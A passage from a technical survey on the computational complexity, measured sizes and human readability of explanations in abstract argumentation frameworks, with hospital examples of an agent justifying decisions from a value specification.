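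Each variable has a guard to prevent both of its values from being added back while φ stays accepted. The guard attacks φ, and two switches attack the guard. One value of the variable attacks the first switch and the other value attacks the second. Adding back both values defeats both switches, so the guard is accepted and φ is rejected. If either value is missing, the switch it would have attacked defeats the guard.

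For the formula (x or y) and (not-x or y), adding back y alone defeats both clause arguments and leaves every guard defeated. φ is then accepted and not-φ is rejected, so the proposed set is not a strong explanation. If the formula also contains the clause (not-y), defeating all three clause arguments requires adding back both values of x or both values of y, and a guard then defeats φ. Any undefeated clause argument also defeats φ, so not-φ is accepted in every case. The proposed set is therefore a strong explanation exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. With 100 variables, there are 200 value arguments and 2^200 ways to add them back.

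Finding a smallest strong explanation is probably harder still. Under admissible semantics, a program can guess a small set, but checking it means solving a Π₂ᵖ problem. This puts the overall problem in Σ₃ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in NP with an oracle for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Niskanen and colleagues conjecture that it is complete for this class.

To support their conjecture about how hard it is to find strong explanations, they prove that a closely related problem is that hard. The problem is to decide, for a formula of the form "there are values for these variables such that, for all values of those, every condition holds", whether some small set of the conditions is already impossible to meet. They translate the search for strong explanations into this problem, which shows that the search is no harder. It could be easier, because the formulas that come from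 frameworks might be a special case. The conjecture still appears to be open.

### Short explanations that are hard to verify

The original hospital example shows what a reader gives up for a shorter explanation. The last column lists the complexity of checking each kind of evidence under admissible semantics.

| Verdict | Evidence | Arguments | Checking this kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| e is accepted | admissible set {a, c, e} | 3 | polynomial time |
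| e is accepted | strong explanation {c, e} | 2 | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| d is rejected | strongly admissible set {a, c}, which attacks d | 2 | polynomial time |
| d is rejected | rejecting subframework {c} | 1 | coNP-complete |

In each pair, the shorter evidence leaves out argument a, the doctor's finding. With five arguments, the reader can make up for the omission by going through the cases. In a large framework, the omitted arguments may be the ones that made checking easy, and the reader then has to repeat the solver's search or trust its result.

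A false explanation of rejection is easier to expose than a false explanation of acceptance. To show that {b} is not enough to reject d, a critic only has to produce the part {a, b, d} and the admissible set {a, d}, which anyone can check. Refuting a strong explanation for e is harder because the critic has to find a part of the framework in which no admissible set contains e, and then convince others that e is rejected there, which brings back the original problem of giving evidence for a rejection.

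Software can check some of what a reader would otherwise have to take on trust. The claim that S is a rejecting subframework translates into the claim that a formula is unsatisfiable, so a SAT solver could log a proof for a separate program to check. The patient would read one argument, and an auditor's software would check the proof, however long it was. Proving that an explanation is strong generally takes more, because the proof has to supply an admissible set for every combination of arguments that somebody might add back. Three sets cover all the combinations in the hospital example, but a larger framework could need exponentially many.

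For an accepted argument, the agent can always give an ordinary admissible set to a reader who wants to check the verdict independently. For some rejections, the agent has no such set to offer. In the discharge example, no strongly admissible set attacks g, so the agent can only name the two objections and the daughter's evening out. The family must then work out for themselves, or take on trust, that no combination of replies would have let the patient go home.

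## Measured sizes of smallest explanations in large frameworks

In theory, even the smallest explanation can be nearly as large as the framework. To find out how large explanations usually are, researchers have run their programs on frameworks from the ICCMA competitions. When they explained why arguments were rejected, they found explanations with more than 4,000 elements in one artificial family of frameworks. In the other frameworks, no explanation they found had more than 50 elements.

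### Rejected arguments

Saribatur and colleagues started with 326 frameworks from the 2019 competition, each of which came with a query argument. They kept that argument if no admissible set contained it, and otherwise drew a different one at random. This gave 211 instances, because every argument in the other 115 frameworks is credulously accepted. The 211 frameworks have between 7 and 10,000 arguments, with a median of 475, and up to 1,039,471 attacks.

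The program computes a smallest "blocker set", which is similar but not identical to a rejecting subframework. In the main variant, a blocker set consists of attackers. The program searches for an admissible set that contains the queried argument, except that the set has to defend against only the attackers in the blocker set. If the program still finds no such set, those attackers are enough to explain the rejection.

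In the hospital example, the two coincide: {c} is both a blocker set and a rejecting subframework for the privacy request, d.

A blocker set can be smaller than the corresponding rejecting subframework. In the version where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks d, the smallest rejecting subframework for d is {a, c}, while the smallest blocker set is {c}. Nothing attacks a, so the solver computes before the search that b can never be defended. It treats this as fixed and leaves a out of the count. Given only the blocker set, the patient would hear about the consent but not about the doctor's finding that makes it valid. If c had no attackers either, the blocker set would be empty.

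The program found a provably smallest blocker set for 85 of the 211 instances under admissible semantics and 95 under stable semantics. The largest of these sets had three attackers under admissible semantics and six under stable. When the blocker sets consisted of attacks instead, the program finished about 50 instances, and none needed more than four attacks. In the cases that Saribatur and colleagues inspected, arguments within a few steps of the queried one were enough to explain its rejection.

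These sizes come from fewer than half of the instances, probably the easier ones. To prove that a set is smallest, a program has to rule out every smaller set. A framework with 475 arguments has about 18 million sets of three arguments and about 15 trillion sets of six. Solvers don't check these sets one by one, but the search still tends to take longer when the smallest explanation is larger, so a time limit tends to exclude large explanations from the results.

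Niskanen and Järvisalo showed how much this selection effect can lead one to underestimate explanation sizes. They built 211 instances from the same competition in the same way and searched for smallest rejecting subframeworks with a program for smallest unsatisfiable sets. It solved more than 80% of the instances, including some whose smallest explanations had over 4,000 elements. The older approach, which they ran for comparison, solved about 40% of the instances when explanations consisted of arguments and about 20% when they consisted of attacks, and it never returned an explanation with more than four arguments or three attacks.

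Every explanation found with more than 50 elements came from AdmBuster, a family of frameworks that Martin Caminada and Mikołaj Podlaszewski submitted to the 2017 competition. The competition's submissions page at TU Wien describes AdmBuster as a benchmark for "(strong) admissibility". Niskanen and Järvisalo do not report how the sizes of the other explanations were distributed, so a reader cannot tell whether most had about five elements or about 40. Up to 42 instances also remained unsolved, so the same selection effect may have excluded large explanations from the results.

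Diagnoses were easier to compute, as the theory predicts. The 2019 instances were too easy to be a useful test, so Niskanen and Järvisalo switched to 193 instances from 2017. Diagnoses made of arguments appeared easier to find than those made of attacks, possibly because a framework usually has many more attacks than arguments. Niskanen and Järvisalo report running times for diagnoses but not their sizes.

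### Accepted arguments

For accepted arguments, Caminada and Harikrishnan compared the output of their pruning method with the longest and shortest possible explanations. They screened 994 competition frameworks but could use only 277. The other 717 had an empty grounded extension, so no argument in them has a strongly admissible explanation. The journal article lists the 2017, 2019 and 2021 competitions as sources, whereas *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach* (Caminada and Harikrishnan, 2022) reports the same number from 2017 and 2019 alone.

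The longest possible explanation is the grounded labelling, which covers every accepted argument and every argument those defeat. The pruned explanation averaged 25% of its size, but the individual results varied widely:

| Size of the pruned explanation, relative to the grounded labelling | Share of the 277 frameworks |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 43% |
| 10–19% | 22% |
| 20–49% | 18% |
| 50–69% | 5% |
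| 100% (no reduction) | 12% |

The frameworks with no reduction account for nearly half of the average, which would be about 15% without them. They must include the AdmBuster frameworks, because the argument that Caminada and Harikrishnan queried there has only one explanation, the whole grounded extension.

Caminada and Harikrishnan give sizes only as percentages, so their experiment shows that pruning removes a great deal, but not whether a person could read what is left. A quarter of a labelling with 40 elements is ten elements, while a quarter of one with 40,000 is 10,000.

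An exact search would rarely have found a smaller labelling. In 91% of the frameworks, the pruned labelling was already as small as possible. On average it was 3% larger than the minimum, and in the worst 1% of cases it was between 51% and 71% larger. A theorem shows that no fast method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the minimum, but these frameworks seldom come close to the worst case.

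Caminada and Harikrishnan, in *An Evaluation of Algorithms for Strong Admissibility*, later used the same 277 frameworks to measure how much more computing time it takes to find a shorter explanation. Running only the building step was fastest. Adding the pruning step roughly doubled the time, and an exact search took more than six times as long as building alone. Recording the min-max numbers added less than 2%.

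These figures imply that the exact search takes about three times as long as building and pruning together. In the journal article, the ratio is about ten and the average difference is 12.5 seconds. The two papers may have averaged the times differently. Either way, the delay would matter little to someone waiting for an explanation of a medical or legal decision.

Dvořák and Wallner tested their exact programs on a larger collection of 698 frameworks and 1,168 queries. In 607 cases the queried argument was not in the grounded extension, so there was nothing to explain. Of the other 561 cases, the program based on answer set programming found a smallest strongly admissible set in 550, and the one based on integer linear programming found one in 482. The faster program handled three quarters of all queries within 1.6 seconds each. Dvořák and Wallner do not report the sizes of the sets.

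### AdmBuster with millions of arguments

The collection included 22 new AdmBuster frameworks with 10,000 to 7 million arguments. Each consists of four groups of arguments with a fixed pattern of attacks between them, and two of the groups contain one argument each. The argument "a" is in the grounded extension, but the only strongly admissible set containing it is the whole grounded extension, so its explanation grows with the framework.

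Dvořák and Wallner queried the argument "a" and one randomly chosen member of the grounded extension. The answer set program solved every framework with up to 2 million arguments. It ran out of memory on ten queries, all in frameworks with at least 3 million arguments. The integer program solved only some of the frameworks with up to 20,000 arguments. It needs a variable for each accepted argument in each round, so 10,000 accepted arguments and 1,000 rounds would require 10 million variables.

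The task is easier than the 2 million figure suggests, because only one set explains "a" and the program has no alternatives to compare. It only has to load the framework, compute the grounded extension and return all of it. A much smaller framework structured like the safeguards example, with a few hundred safeguards that answer overlapping sets of objections, could take far longer because the program would have to choose among many possible defences.

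AdmBuster also shows that a framework can be easy for a solver and still have explanations that nobody would read.

### Strong explanations and newer experiments

Finding a smallest strong explanation should be harder still, because the verdict must stay the same no matter what else is added back. Niskanen and colleagues tested this on the 2019 frameworks, picking a random accepted argument from each. Under admissible semantics, their method found a smallest strong explanation in all 324 cases, each in under 1,000 seconds. Under stable semantics, it solved 200 of 312.

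These results depended heavily on which solver the program used. Niskanen and colleagues tried two. One solved all 324 admissible cases but only 150 stable ones, while the other solved 200 stable cases but at most 221 admissible ones. A developer might therefore want to run both. The reported results include running times but not explanation sizes.

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) describes a newer experiment with a different kind of framework, where arguments have numerical strengths and can support as well as attack one another. The experiment generated 50 frameworks of each size and computed all the minimal explanations for each one. Computing the strengths was fast, but computing the explanations became slow as the frameworks approached 100 arguments, taking up to about 12.5 seconds.

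The limit of 100 arguments applies to listing every minimal explanation, which is a much larger task than finding one smallest explanation in a framework of 2 million arguments. The frameworks are also not directly comparable. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* suggests sampling possible explanations instead of searching through all of them.

The table lists the limits for each experiment on ordinary frameworks.

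| Experiment | Type of explanation | Limits per query | Smallest explanation found | Sizes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saribatur and colleagues | Blocker set of attackers | 900 s, 8 GB | 85 of 211 (admissible), 95 of 211 (stable) | Up to 3 (admissible) or 6 (stable) |
| Niskanen and Järvisalo | Rejecting subframework | 1,800 s, 16 GB | Over 80% of 211 | Some over 4,000; at most 50 outside AdmBuster |
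| Dvořák and Wallner | Strongly admissible set | 900 s, 8 GB | 550 of 561 | None |
| Caminada and Harikrishnan | Strongly admissible labelling | 1,000 s, 8 GB | 91% of 277, by pruning | 25% of the grounded labelling on average |
| Niskanen and colleagues | Strong explanation of acceptance | 3,600 s, 16 GB | 324 of 324 (admissible), 200 of 312 (stable) | None |

### What makes an explanation long

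The size of an explanation for an accepted argument depends on how many rounds of attack and reply the defence takes, how many attackers each argument has, and how often one reply answers several attackers.

If a defence takes five rounds and every accepted argument before the last round has one attacker, the explanation has six arguments. If each has three attackers instead, and every attacker needs a separate reply, the number of new arguments triples in each round, giving 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364. If a single reply answers all three attackers of an argument, the explanation again has six arguments, but its labelling has 21 elements because it includes the 15 defeated attackers.

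The number of arguments in an explanation grows slowly with the length of a chain of replies, but it multiplies when every step has several attackers. Overlap between the replies can cancel most of that growth. A value specification built on a few general principles might therefore have short explanations even if each decision faces many objections, while one that answers every objection with a separate exception might need long ones.

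None of these experiments provides all three quantities for each framework, so it is unclear which matters most in practice. The pruning method usually finds a smallest labelling, even though it always picks the reply with the shortest chain behind it, regardless of how many attackers that reply has. This suggests that either short chains usually come with small defences in these frameworks, or there is rarely a real choice between replies. As a small improvement, Caminada and Harikrishnan suggest choosing the reply with the fewest attackers when several tie for the shortest chain.

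A single objection is enough to explain a rejection if nothing can answer it. The explanation grows when each objection has an answer but the answers conflict, so that only the full set of objections is decisive, as in the formula with 101 clauses.

### Random queries and artificial frameworks

Many of the queries in these experiments were random, which probably makes explanations look shorter than they would be for the people affected by a decision. Someone who is refused treatment, for example, will ask about the conclusion rather than a random argument. In the example with 364 accepted arguments, 243 have no attackers, so each of those is its own complete explanation. A randomly chosen accepted argument needs an explanation of 5.5 arguments on average, while the conclusion at the top needs all 364.

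The frameworks also differ from a plausible value specification. Of the 994 that Caminada and Harikrishnan screened, 717 have an empty grounded extension, which means that every argument in them has an attacker. A hospital's framework would surely contain some undisputed facts. Every argument is credulously accepted in the 115 frameworks that Saribatur and colleagues had to leave out, so an agent that acted on any defensible argument would never have grounds to refuse a request.

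The size of the frameworks in a benchmark family can also simply result from how someone generated them. In the 2023 data listed in *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse*, AdmBuster frameworks average about 40,000 arguments, while no other family averages more than 3,000. Claims about "the largest benchmarks" are therefore mostly about AdmBuster.

Difficult frameworks aren't necessarily a good test of explanation length either. *The KWT Benchmark Generator for ICCMA 2025*, by Kuhlmann and Thimm, describes a generator built to challenge solvers, but AdmBuster shows that how hard an argument is to settle can have little to do with how long its explanation is.

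Odekerken's *Argumentation benchmarks from the wild* presents a generator that matches practice more closely. Its frameworks are similar in structure to those behind the Dutch police system for reports of online trade fraud. It appeared in 2025, after all the size measurements above, and nobody seems to have measured smallest explanations on its frameworks. Doing so would take little effort and be useful, especially if the queries were the system's actual conclusions instead of random arguments. However, fraud reports are a narrow subject, and their arguments may conflict less than a broad set of values would.

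The competition results so far indicate that small explanations are common in large frameworks and that programs can often find them. The results do not give a reliable estimate of how often a value specification would need hundreds of arguments to justify one decision.

### Long explanations with a regular pattern

Niskanen and Järvisalo suggest that the huge AdmBuster explanations may have compact representations, because the frameworks follow a fixed pattern. They did not test this, but the ten-level framework from earlier shows how it could work. If that framework had 2,000 levels, the explanation for x0 would contain 2,001 arguments. One could still explain it in a sentence: nothing attacks the last argument, and each argument in the sequence defeats both attackers of the one before it. A reader could check that step once and use a program to confirm that all 2,000 levels fit the pattern.

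Most sets of arguments have no such pattern. Specifying an arbitrary 4,000 arguments from a list of 10,000 takes about 9,700 bits, or roughly 1,200 characters of ordinary text, not counting the content of the arguments.

However, a short description is not always an explanation. If only one set fits the description "the smallest set that defends e", the phrase identifies it exactly, however large and irregular it is, but the reader would have to run a solver to find out which arguments it contains. The description of the 2,000 levels is better because it shows why each argument is accepted.

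Whether this would help with a value specification depends on where the repetition comes from. Suppose software applies one rule about consent to 4,000 patients and creates a separate argument for each. An explanation that uses all 4,000 arguments could reasonably be shortened to "every patient on the list has consented". But if the arguments each rest on a different moral reason, a regular pattern of attacks saves the reader very little work, because the reader might reject any one of those reasons.

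## How much argument structure people can follow

Outside the AdmBuster family, the smallest explanations of rejection that programs found had at most 50 elements. Nobody seems to have tested whether a person can follow 50 arguments and the attacks between them. The largest framework in the experiments described below had eight arguments.

To test readability, one first has to decide what a reader should be able to do. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people a set of rules explaining a program's recommendations and set them three tasks:

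- simulation: work out what the program will recommend
- verification: check whether a given recommendation fits the rules
- counterfactual: say whether the answer changes when one input changes

They recorded accuracy, response time and how easy people found each explanation to use.

All three tasks work for the hospital's five arguments. For simulation, the reader sees the arguments and attacks and says whether the agent will tell the daughter the test result. For verification, the reader checks that {a, c, e} answers every attack on its members. For a counterfactual, the reader might predict what the agent would do if no doctor had found the patient capable (a). The daughter would still get the result, because b would then defeat the privacy request, but many people would probably guess that the agent would stay silent, since a is part of the explanation. Removing the consent, c, does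 reverse the decision. A reader could remember {a, c, e} and still be wrong about the effects of removing a and c.

### Judging three arguments

The simplest test uses three arguments, where C attacks B and B attacks A. All of Dung's semantics accept C and A and reject B. Researchers call this simple reinstatement, because C restores A by defeating its attacker.

In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) showed 1,048 people a set of three arguments in which C attacks B and B attacks A, and asked them to rate the strength of each from 1 to 5. In one version, A claimed that it would not rain, B pointed to the clouds, and C replied that clouds of that type do not produce rain. A person's ratings complied with simple reinstatement if they rated C at least as strong as A, and A stronger than B. Only 10.3% to 16.5% of people complied,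 depending on the group.

Random ratings would comply 16% of the time, but these people were not answering at random. In the group that saw the rain arguments with a graph, the average ratings were 4.12 for C, 3.17 for B and 2.34 for A. Petrović and colleagues suggest that A scored low because it was a bare claim with no reason attached. If so, a reader could understand that C defeats B and still call A a weak argument. Readers of a value specification have a different task, which is to work out which arguments the framework accepts.

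In the experiment by Petrović and colleagues, showing participants the graph made no significant difference. It helped in an earlier experiment by Vesic, Yun and Teovanović, but those participants had first gone through a tutorial and several tasks. Petrović and colleagues think people may need to learn what the arrows mean. Their participants spent an average of 100 seconds on the whole questionnaire.

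Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, asked people to rate their confidence in the conclusion of argument A from 1 to 7. They recruited 130 people for each of three experiments. In the first, average confidence was 5.61 when people had seen only A. It fell when B appeared and recovered to only 5.21 after C. The remaining drop of 0.4 points is about 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

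Showing all three arguments at once gave an average of 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. In the third experiment, people first read general versions of the arguments, such as "a car will halt if its battery is not working". This raised confidence both before and after the attack, but confidence still fell by about the same amount. The all-at-once version had the most dropouts, 26% compared with 21% and 15%, which Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues mention as a possible sign that it was more demanding. But the difference between 26% and 21% is only seven people.

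### Seeing which argument attacks which

A simpler explanation for the lost confidence may be that participants thought the arguments attacked each other. Six of the eight argument sets in those experiments came from a study published in 2010, and Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, had already tested how people read them. The designers meant the attacks to go one way, but only 17% of students and 44% of argumentation researchers read them that way. Most people read the attacks as mutual. If B and C attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, and it is reasonable to be less sure of A.

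Cramer and Guillaume tested new argument sets alongside the older ones. Students identified attacks and absent attacks as intended in 74% of cases for the new sets and 56% for the older ones, and researchers did so in 84% and 73%. A reader who sees a mutual attack where the framework records a one-way attack is working with a different framework from the solver's. People writing a value specification would face the same problem.

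Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, tested 130 students on sets of three, four or five arguments. The students drew the attacks as arrows and then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. For both tasks, they answered alone, discussed their answers in a group of three to five, and answered alone again.

In the five-argument set, C, D and E attack one another in a ring and all three attack B, which attacks A. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five undecided. A less common rule called CF2 accepts A. It doesn't require accepted arguments to defend themselves, and instead picks as many arguments from each ring as it can without a conflict. Here it picks one of C, D and E, and any of them defeats B.

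| Answers | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Intended attacks that students drew | 64% | 80% |
| Absent attacks that students correctly left out | 80% | 81% |
| Verdicts matching grounded semantics | 44% | 49% |
| Verdicts matching preferred semantics | 58% | 68% |
| Verdicts matching CF2 | 60% | 72% |

Random answers would match a verdict a third of the time. Students rarely invented attacks, but working alone they missed more than a third of the real ones. Discussion helped them miss fewer, with an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 1.17. That would normally count as very large, but Guillaume and colleagues calculated it across arrows, each averaged over many students, so it overstates how much a typical student improved. They also acknowledge that some students may simply have gone along with their group.

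The students' own drawings predicted their final verdicts less well than the intended framework did. CF2 matched 64% of the verdicts when applied to the framework each student had drawn, and 72% when applied to the intended one. Apparently many students could draw the attacks but did not use the drawing when deciding which arguments to accept. The session took about 45 minutes and involved at most five arguments.

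### Twelve frameworks of up to eight arguments

The largest frameworks appear in Cramer and Guillaume (2019), *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*. They gave 61 students a story about an island with buried treasure, where some islanders lie. Each argument reports what one islander says, and an attack is a claim that another islander is not trustworthy. The twelve frameworks had three to eight arguments each, 60 in all, and each student worked through six of them. The students saw both the text and a graph, and again discussed each framework in a group before giving a final answer.

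Cramer and Guillaume compared these final answers with six semantics, including semi-stable, stage and stage2. Semi-stable and stage semantics keep the number of arguments that are neither accepted nor defeated as low as possible. Stage2 works through one ring or cluster at a time, as CF2 does, but applies the stage rule to each. For each semantics, Cramer and Guillaume counted sceptically accepted arguments as accepted, arguments that every extension attacked as rejected, and the rest as undecided.

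| Semantics | Agreement, all 61 students | Agreement, 49 coherent students |
|---|---|---|
| CF2 | 75% | 82% |
| Grounded | 75% | 83% |
| Preferred | 68% | 75% |
| Stage2 | 68% | 74% |
| Semi-stable | 63% | 68% |
| Stage | 63% | 67% |

Students counted as coherent if more than 80% of their answers were consistent with each other. For example, someone who rejects every attacker of an argument should accept the argument. Overall, 87% of answers were consistent, so most people followed the basic logic of attack and defence even with up to eight arguments.

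The high score for grounded semantics is misleading because this semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" every time would have agreed with it on 80% of the arguments, more than the actual students did. Cramer and Guillaume think that 22 of the 49 coherent students used a similar shortcut, choosing "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt. CF2 was the best match for the other 27, at 80%.

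The published analysis covers only the answers given after discussion, so it cannot show how much discussion helped. It also does not compare small frameworks with large ones. The closest evidence about size is that the shortcut seemed more common than in the 2018 experiment. Cramer and Guillaume attribute this to the more complex frameworks and the fictional story, but they changed both at once, so the two effects cannot be separated.

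*An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2023) later proposed a variant of CF2 that fits the island answers better than any existing semantics. New data would be a stronger test, because those answers were already available. Preferred semantics disagreed with almost a third of the students' answers, so if a value specification used it, readers might often mispredict what the agent will do. Some would have misread the framework, while others would have a different idea of when to accept an argument.

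### When the arguments are about values

The island story keeps people's own opinions from interfering, which a value specification cannot do. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* describes four experiments on frameworks in which each argument promotes a value. An attack in these frameworks fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

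*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports a series of experiments. In the first, 64 students read about a diabetic who breaks into an acquaintance's house to take insulin, and then read four arguments about the right to life and the right to property. Across the experiments, people tended to accept the arguments that promoted values they held, regardless of the attacks they saw between the arguments. They also often thought that one argument promoted several values.

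This is a serious problem for predicting an agent. A reader who strongly believes in privacy might read the hospital's explanation, decide that the daughter should not get the result, and never notice that the consent defeats the privacy request. Their objection could still be good, but they would be wrong about what the agent will do.

### Longer rules and larger graphs

None of these experiments varied the length of an explanation while keeping everything else the same. Lage and colleagues did so for rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens. They varied the number and length of the rules, how often terms recurred, and how many newly defined concepts the reader had to learn. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, across all three tasks and both topics.

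That finding probably carries over. An explanation with three arguments could still be hard to follow if it relies on special definitions of "capacity", "consent" and "next of kin". The effect of adding a rule is less likely to carry over, because a reader can scan a list for the rule that applies and ignore the rest, but whether an argument in a framework stands depends on its attackers, and on their attackers in turn.

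Shorter explanations are not always better. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which longer explanations made a program harder for people to simulate, but they also cite studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. In another study they cite, very detailed explanations from medical software made people trust it more and rely on it too much, while short ones reduced trust.

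People often cite limits on working memory as a reason to keep explanations short. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a familiar group, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The limit applies to what a reader holds in mind at one time, so people may be able to follow an explanation with more than seven arguments. In a chain of 50 arguments, each attacked only by the one before, the reader needs to remember only whether the previous argument stood. A much smaller framework with many branches could be harder, because the reader has to keep track of several unfinished lines of attack. Writing down each result would help in both cases.

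The evidence about size is better for graphs. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people with a computer science background to find the shortest path between two points in drawings of 42 networks, each with 25 to 175 points joined by lines. People failed more than half of the trials on networks with 50 or more points when there were six lines per point, and on networks with more than 100 points when there were two. Physical signs of mental effort rose as the task got harder and then fell, probably because people had given up.

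Tracing a line of attack through a drawing is a similar task, so a single picture of 5,000 arguments would almost certainly be useless. The exact limits are less likely to apply to frameworks. The hospital's five arguments have five attacks, which makes the framework sparser than any network in the experiment, and a framework that sparse might stay readable at larger sizes. But its readers would have to follow every attacker instead of one path, track each attack's direction, and read a sentence for each argument. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of earlier graph-reading experiments, notes that researchers have rarely tested these limits directly.

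### An experiment on large frameworks

Recent work on argument-based explanations does not show how much argument structure people can follow. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, call their dialogues "arguably more intuitive" than existing explanations and illustrate this with a four-step exchange about whether a man called Victor is a researcher. The contributions they list are formal and do not include a test with readers. *Graphionale* (2026) describes a design study in which ten people compared text and graph versions of an AI system's reasons. The arrows in those graphs show which statements support which, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of how well people follow attacks.

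A useful experiment would vary the size of the framework and the size of the explanation separately. The frameworks could have 10, 100 or 1,000 arguments, and the smallest explanations could have 3, 10, 30 or 100, where the framework is large enough. The text would be based on the island story, which Cramer and Guillaume designed to work for frameworks of any complexity. Some explanations should be simple chains and others should branch, because the number of arguments alone may be a poor guide to difficulty.

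One group of participants would see only the explanation of a single verdict. They would check it for a planted error and say whether removing a particular argument would change the verdict. Another group would study the whole framework and then predict verdicts whose explanations they had not seen. The two groups' tasks would measure different abilities, since a person might be able to follow individual explanations without understanding the whole framework.

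Participants would first need some training in the semantics and a check that they see the intended attacks. Both steps could follow *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), which tested a diagram notation for security threats using a training video followed by true-or-false questions about small diagrams. In the main test, half of the removals should change the verdict, so that giving the same answer every time scores only 50%.

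Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% correct would take roughly 290 people per group if each answered one question, and fewer if each answered several. Petrović and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour. At that rate, 45 minutes with 1,000 people would cost about £6,750 before fees.

A second round should replace the islanders with real disputes about privacy or medical treatment. It would need to ask people what the agent will do and, separately, whether they agree with it.

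## Ways to shorten an explanation and what each leaves out

Even the smallest explanation may contain more arguments than a reader can follow. A system can show less by merging arguments, revealing them only on request, answering a narrower question, or replacing them with numbers or prose. Each of these methods hides part of the explanation, which may be the part a reader wants to challenge.

### Merging arguments into groups

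*Existential Abstraction on Argumentation Frameworks via Clustering* (Saribatur and Wallner, 2021) merges arguments into clusters. One cluster attacks another if any argument in the first attacks any argument in the second.

In the five-argument hospital example, the doctor's finding (a), the claim of incapacity (b) and the consent (c) all bear on whether the patient validly consented, so it seems natural to merge them into one cluster, which leaves three nodes in the diagram. The cluster attacks itself because a attacks b. It also attacks the privacy request (d), which attacks the decision to tell the daughter (e).

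Under Dung's definition, no admissible set could contain the cluster, because it attacks itself. Saribatur and Wallner use a more lenient rule, which requires only unmerged arguments to avoid attacking one another and to be defended against every attacker. A cluster is exempt because the diagram no longer shows which of its members attack which.

This rule allows the cluster together with e, which matches the real admissible set {a, c, e}. But it also allows the cluster together with d, although no admissible set in the original framework contains d. The cluster attacks both d and itself, so it appears to defend d against its own attack. Saribatur and Wallner call a set like this spurious, and call a grouping faithful if it produces none.

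A reader cannot tell from the diagram which sets are spurious. In Saribatur and Wallner's example, three arguments all attack one another, one of them attacks a fourth, and the fourth attacks a fifth. Merging the three gives the same diagram as in the hospital example, but here the grouping is faithful, because the fourth argument is acceptable alongside either of the two merged arguments that do not attack it.

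Smaller clusters don't necessarily help. Only one of the ten ways to merge two of the hospital's arguments is faithful. It merges the doctor's finding with the decision to tell the daughter, so it is useless to anyone asking about that decision.

The lenient rule never misses a real admissible set, and Saribatur and Wallner prove that no rule with this guarantee could allow fewer sets. But checking whether a set is spurious can be as hard as the original problem. For example, merging everything except φ in the framework built from a logical formula leaves a diagram with only two nodes, and the rule always allows the set containing both. That set is real exactly when some admissible set contains φ, so checking it means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

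To check that a whole grouping is faithful, a program must confirm that every set the rule allows has a match in the original framework. The check is therefore in Π₂ᵖ, as is the question of whether a solver can complete a Sudoku whatever the setter does.

In *Under-Approximating Semantics in Clustered Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Apostolakis and Wallner (2026) take the opposite approach for frameworks built from rules and assumptions. They accept a set of clusters only if every framework the diagram could represent has a matching set. This rules out spurious sets but can also exclude real ones. Reasoning with their clusters has the same worst-case complexity as reasoning without them.

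Applying the same caution to the hospital's diagram would exclude both d and e. It would exclude e because the only member of the cluster that attacks d might, as far as the diagram shows, itself be defeated, and e would then fail. With both excluded, the son would learn nothing about why the agent told his sister.

Merging arguments matters less when the difference between them doesn't affect the decision. In Apostolakis and Wallner's example, a cancer patient is considering exercise to reduce the side effects of chemotherapy. Joint pain and joint inflammation both count against exercise, so the simplified version merges them into "arthritis". A patient who has joint pain but disputes the inflammation would lose little from the merge, because the pain alone is enough to count against exercise.

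### Answering one objection at a time

A conversation can shorten an explanation by covering only the part the reader asks about. The earlier example had three attackers at each step and 364 accepted arguments. Its complete defence has 727 arguments, counting the attackers, and Caminada's discussion game would need 1,454 moves to go through it.

Suppose a reader raises one objection, then one objection to the reply, and so on. After five exchanges, the reader reaches an argument that nothing attacks, having seen only 11 arguments. There are 243 such conversations, so a reader who tries ten has followed about 4% of them.

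Under grounded semantics, the agent can prepare for all 243 in polynomial time. It chooses its replies by their min-max numbers, as the pruning method does, and never has to find a smallest explanation.

Readers can also divide the checking among themselves. If the agent always gives the same reply to the same objection, and the readers together follow every branch to an unattacked argument, they have shown that the conclusion is in the grounded extension.

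This doesn't work for credulous acceptance. In the discharge example, no admissible set contains g, the argument for sending the patient home. Suppose one relative asks who will stay with the patient and another asks who will fetch the medicine. The agent names the daughter both times. If the first relative objects that she will be out, the agent answers that she will be at home. If the second objects that she will be at home, it answers that she will be out.

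Both relatives could leave satisfied even though the agent has contradicted itself. To prevent this, the agent has to commit to one admissible set before the conversations begin and take all its replies from it.

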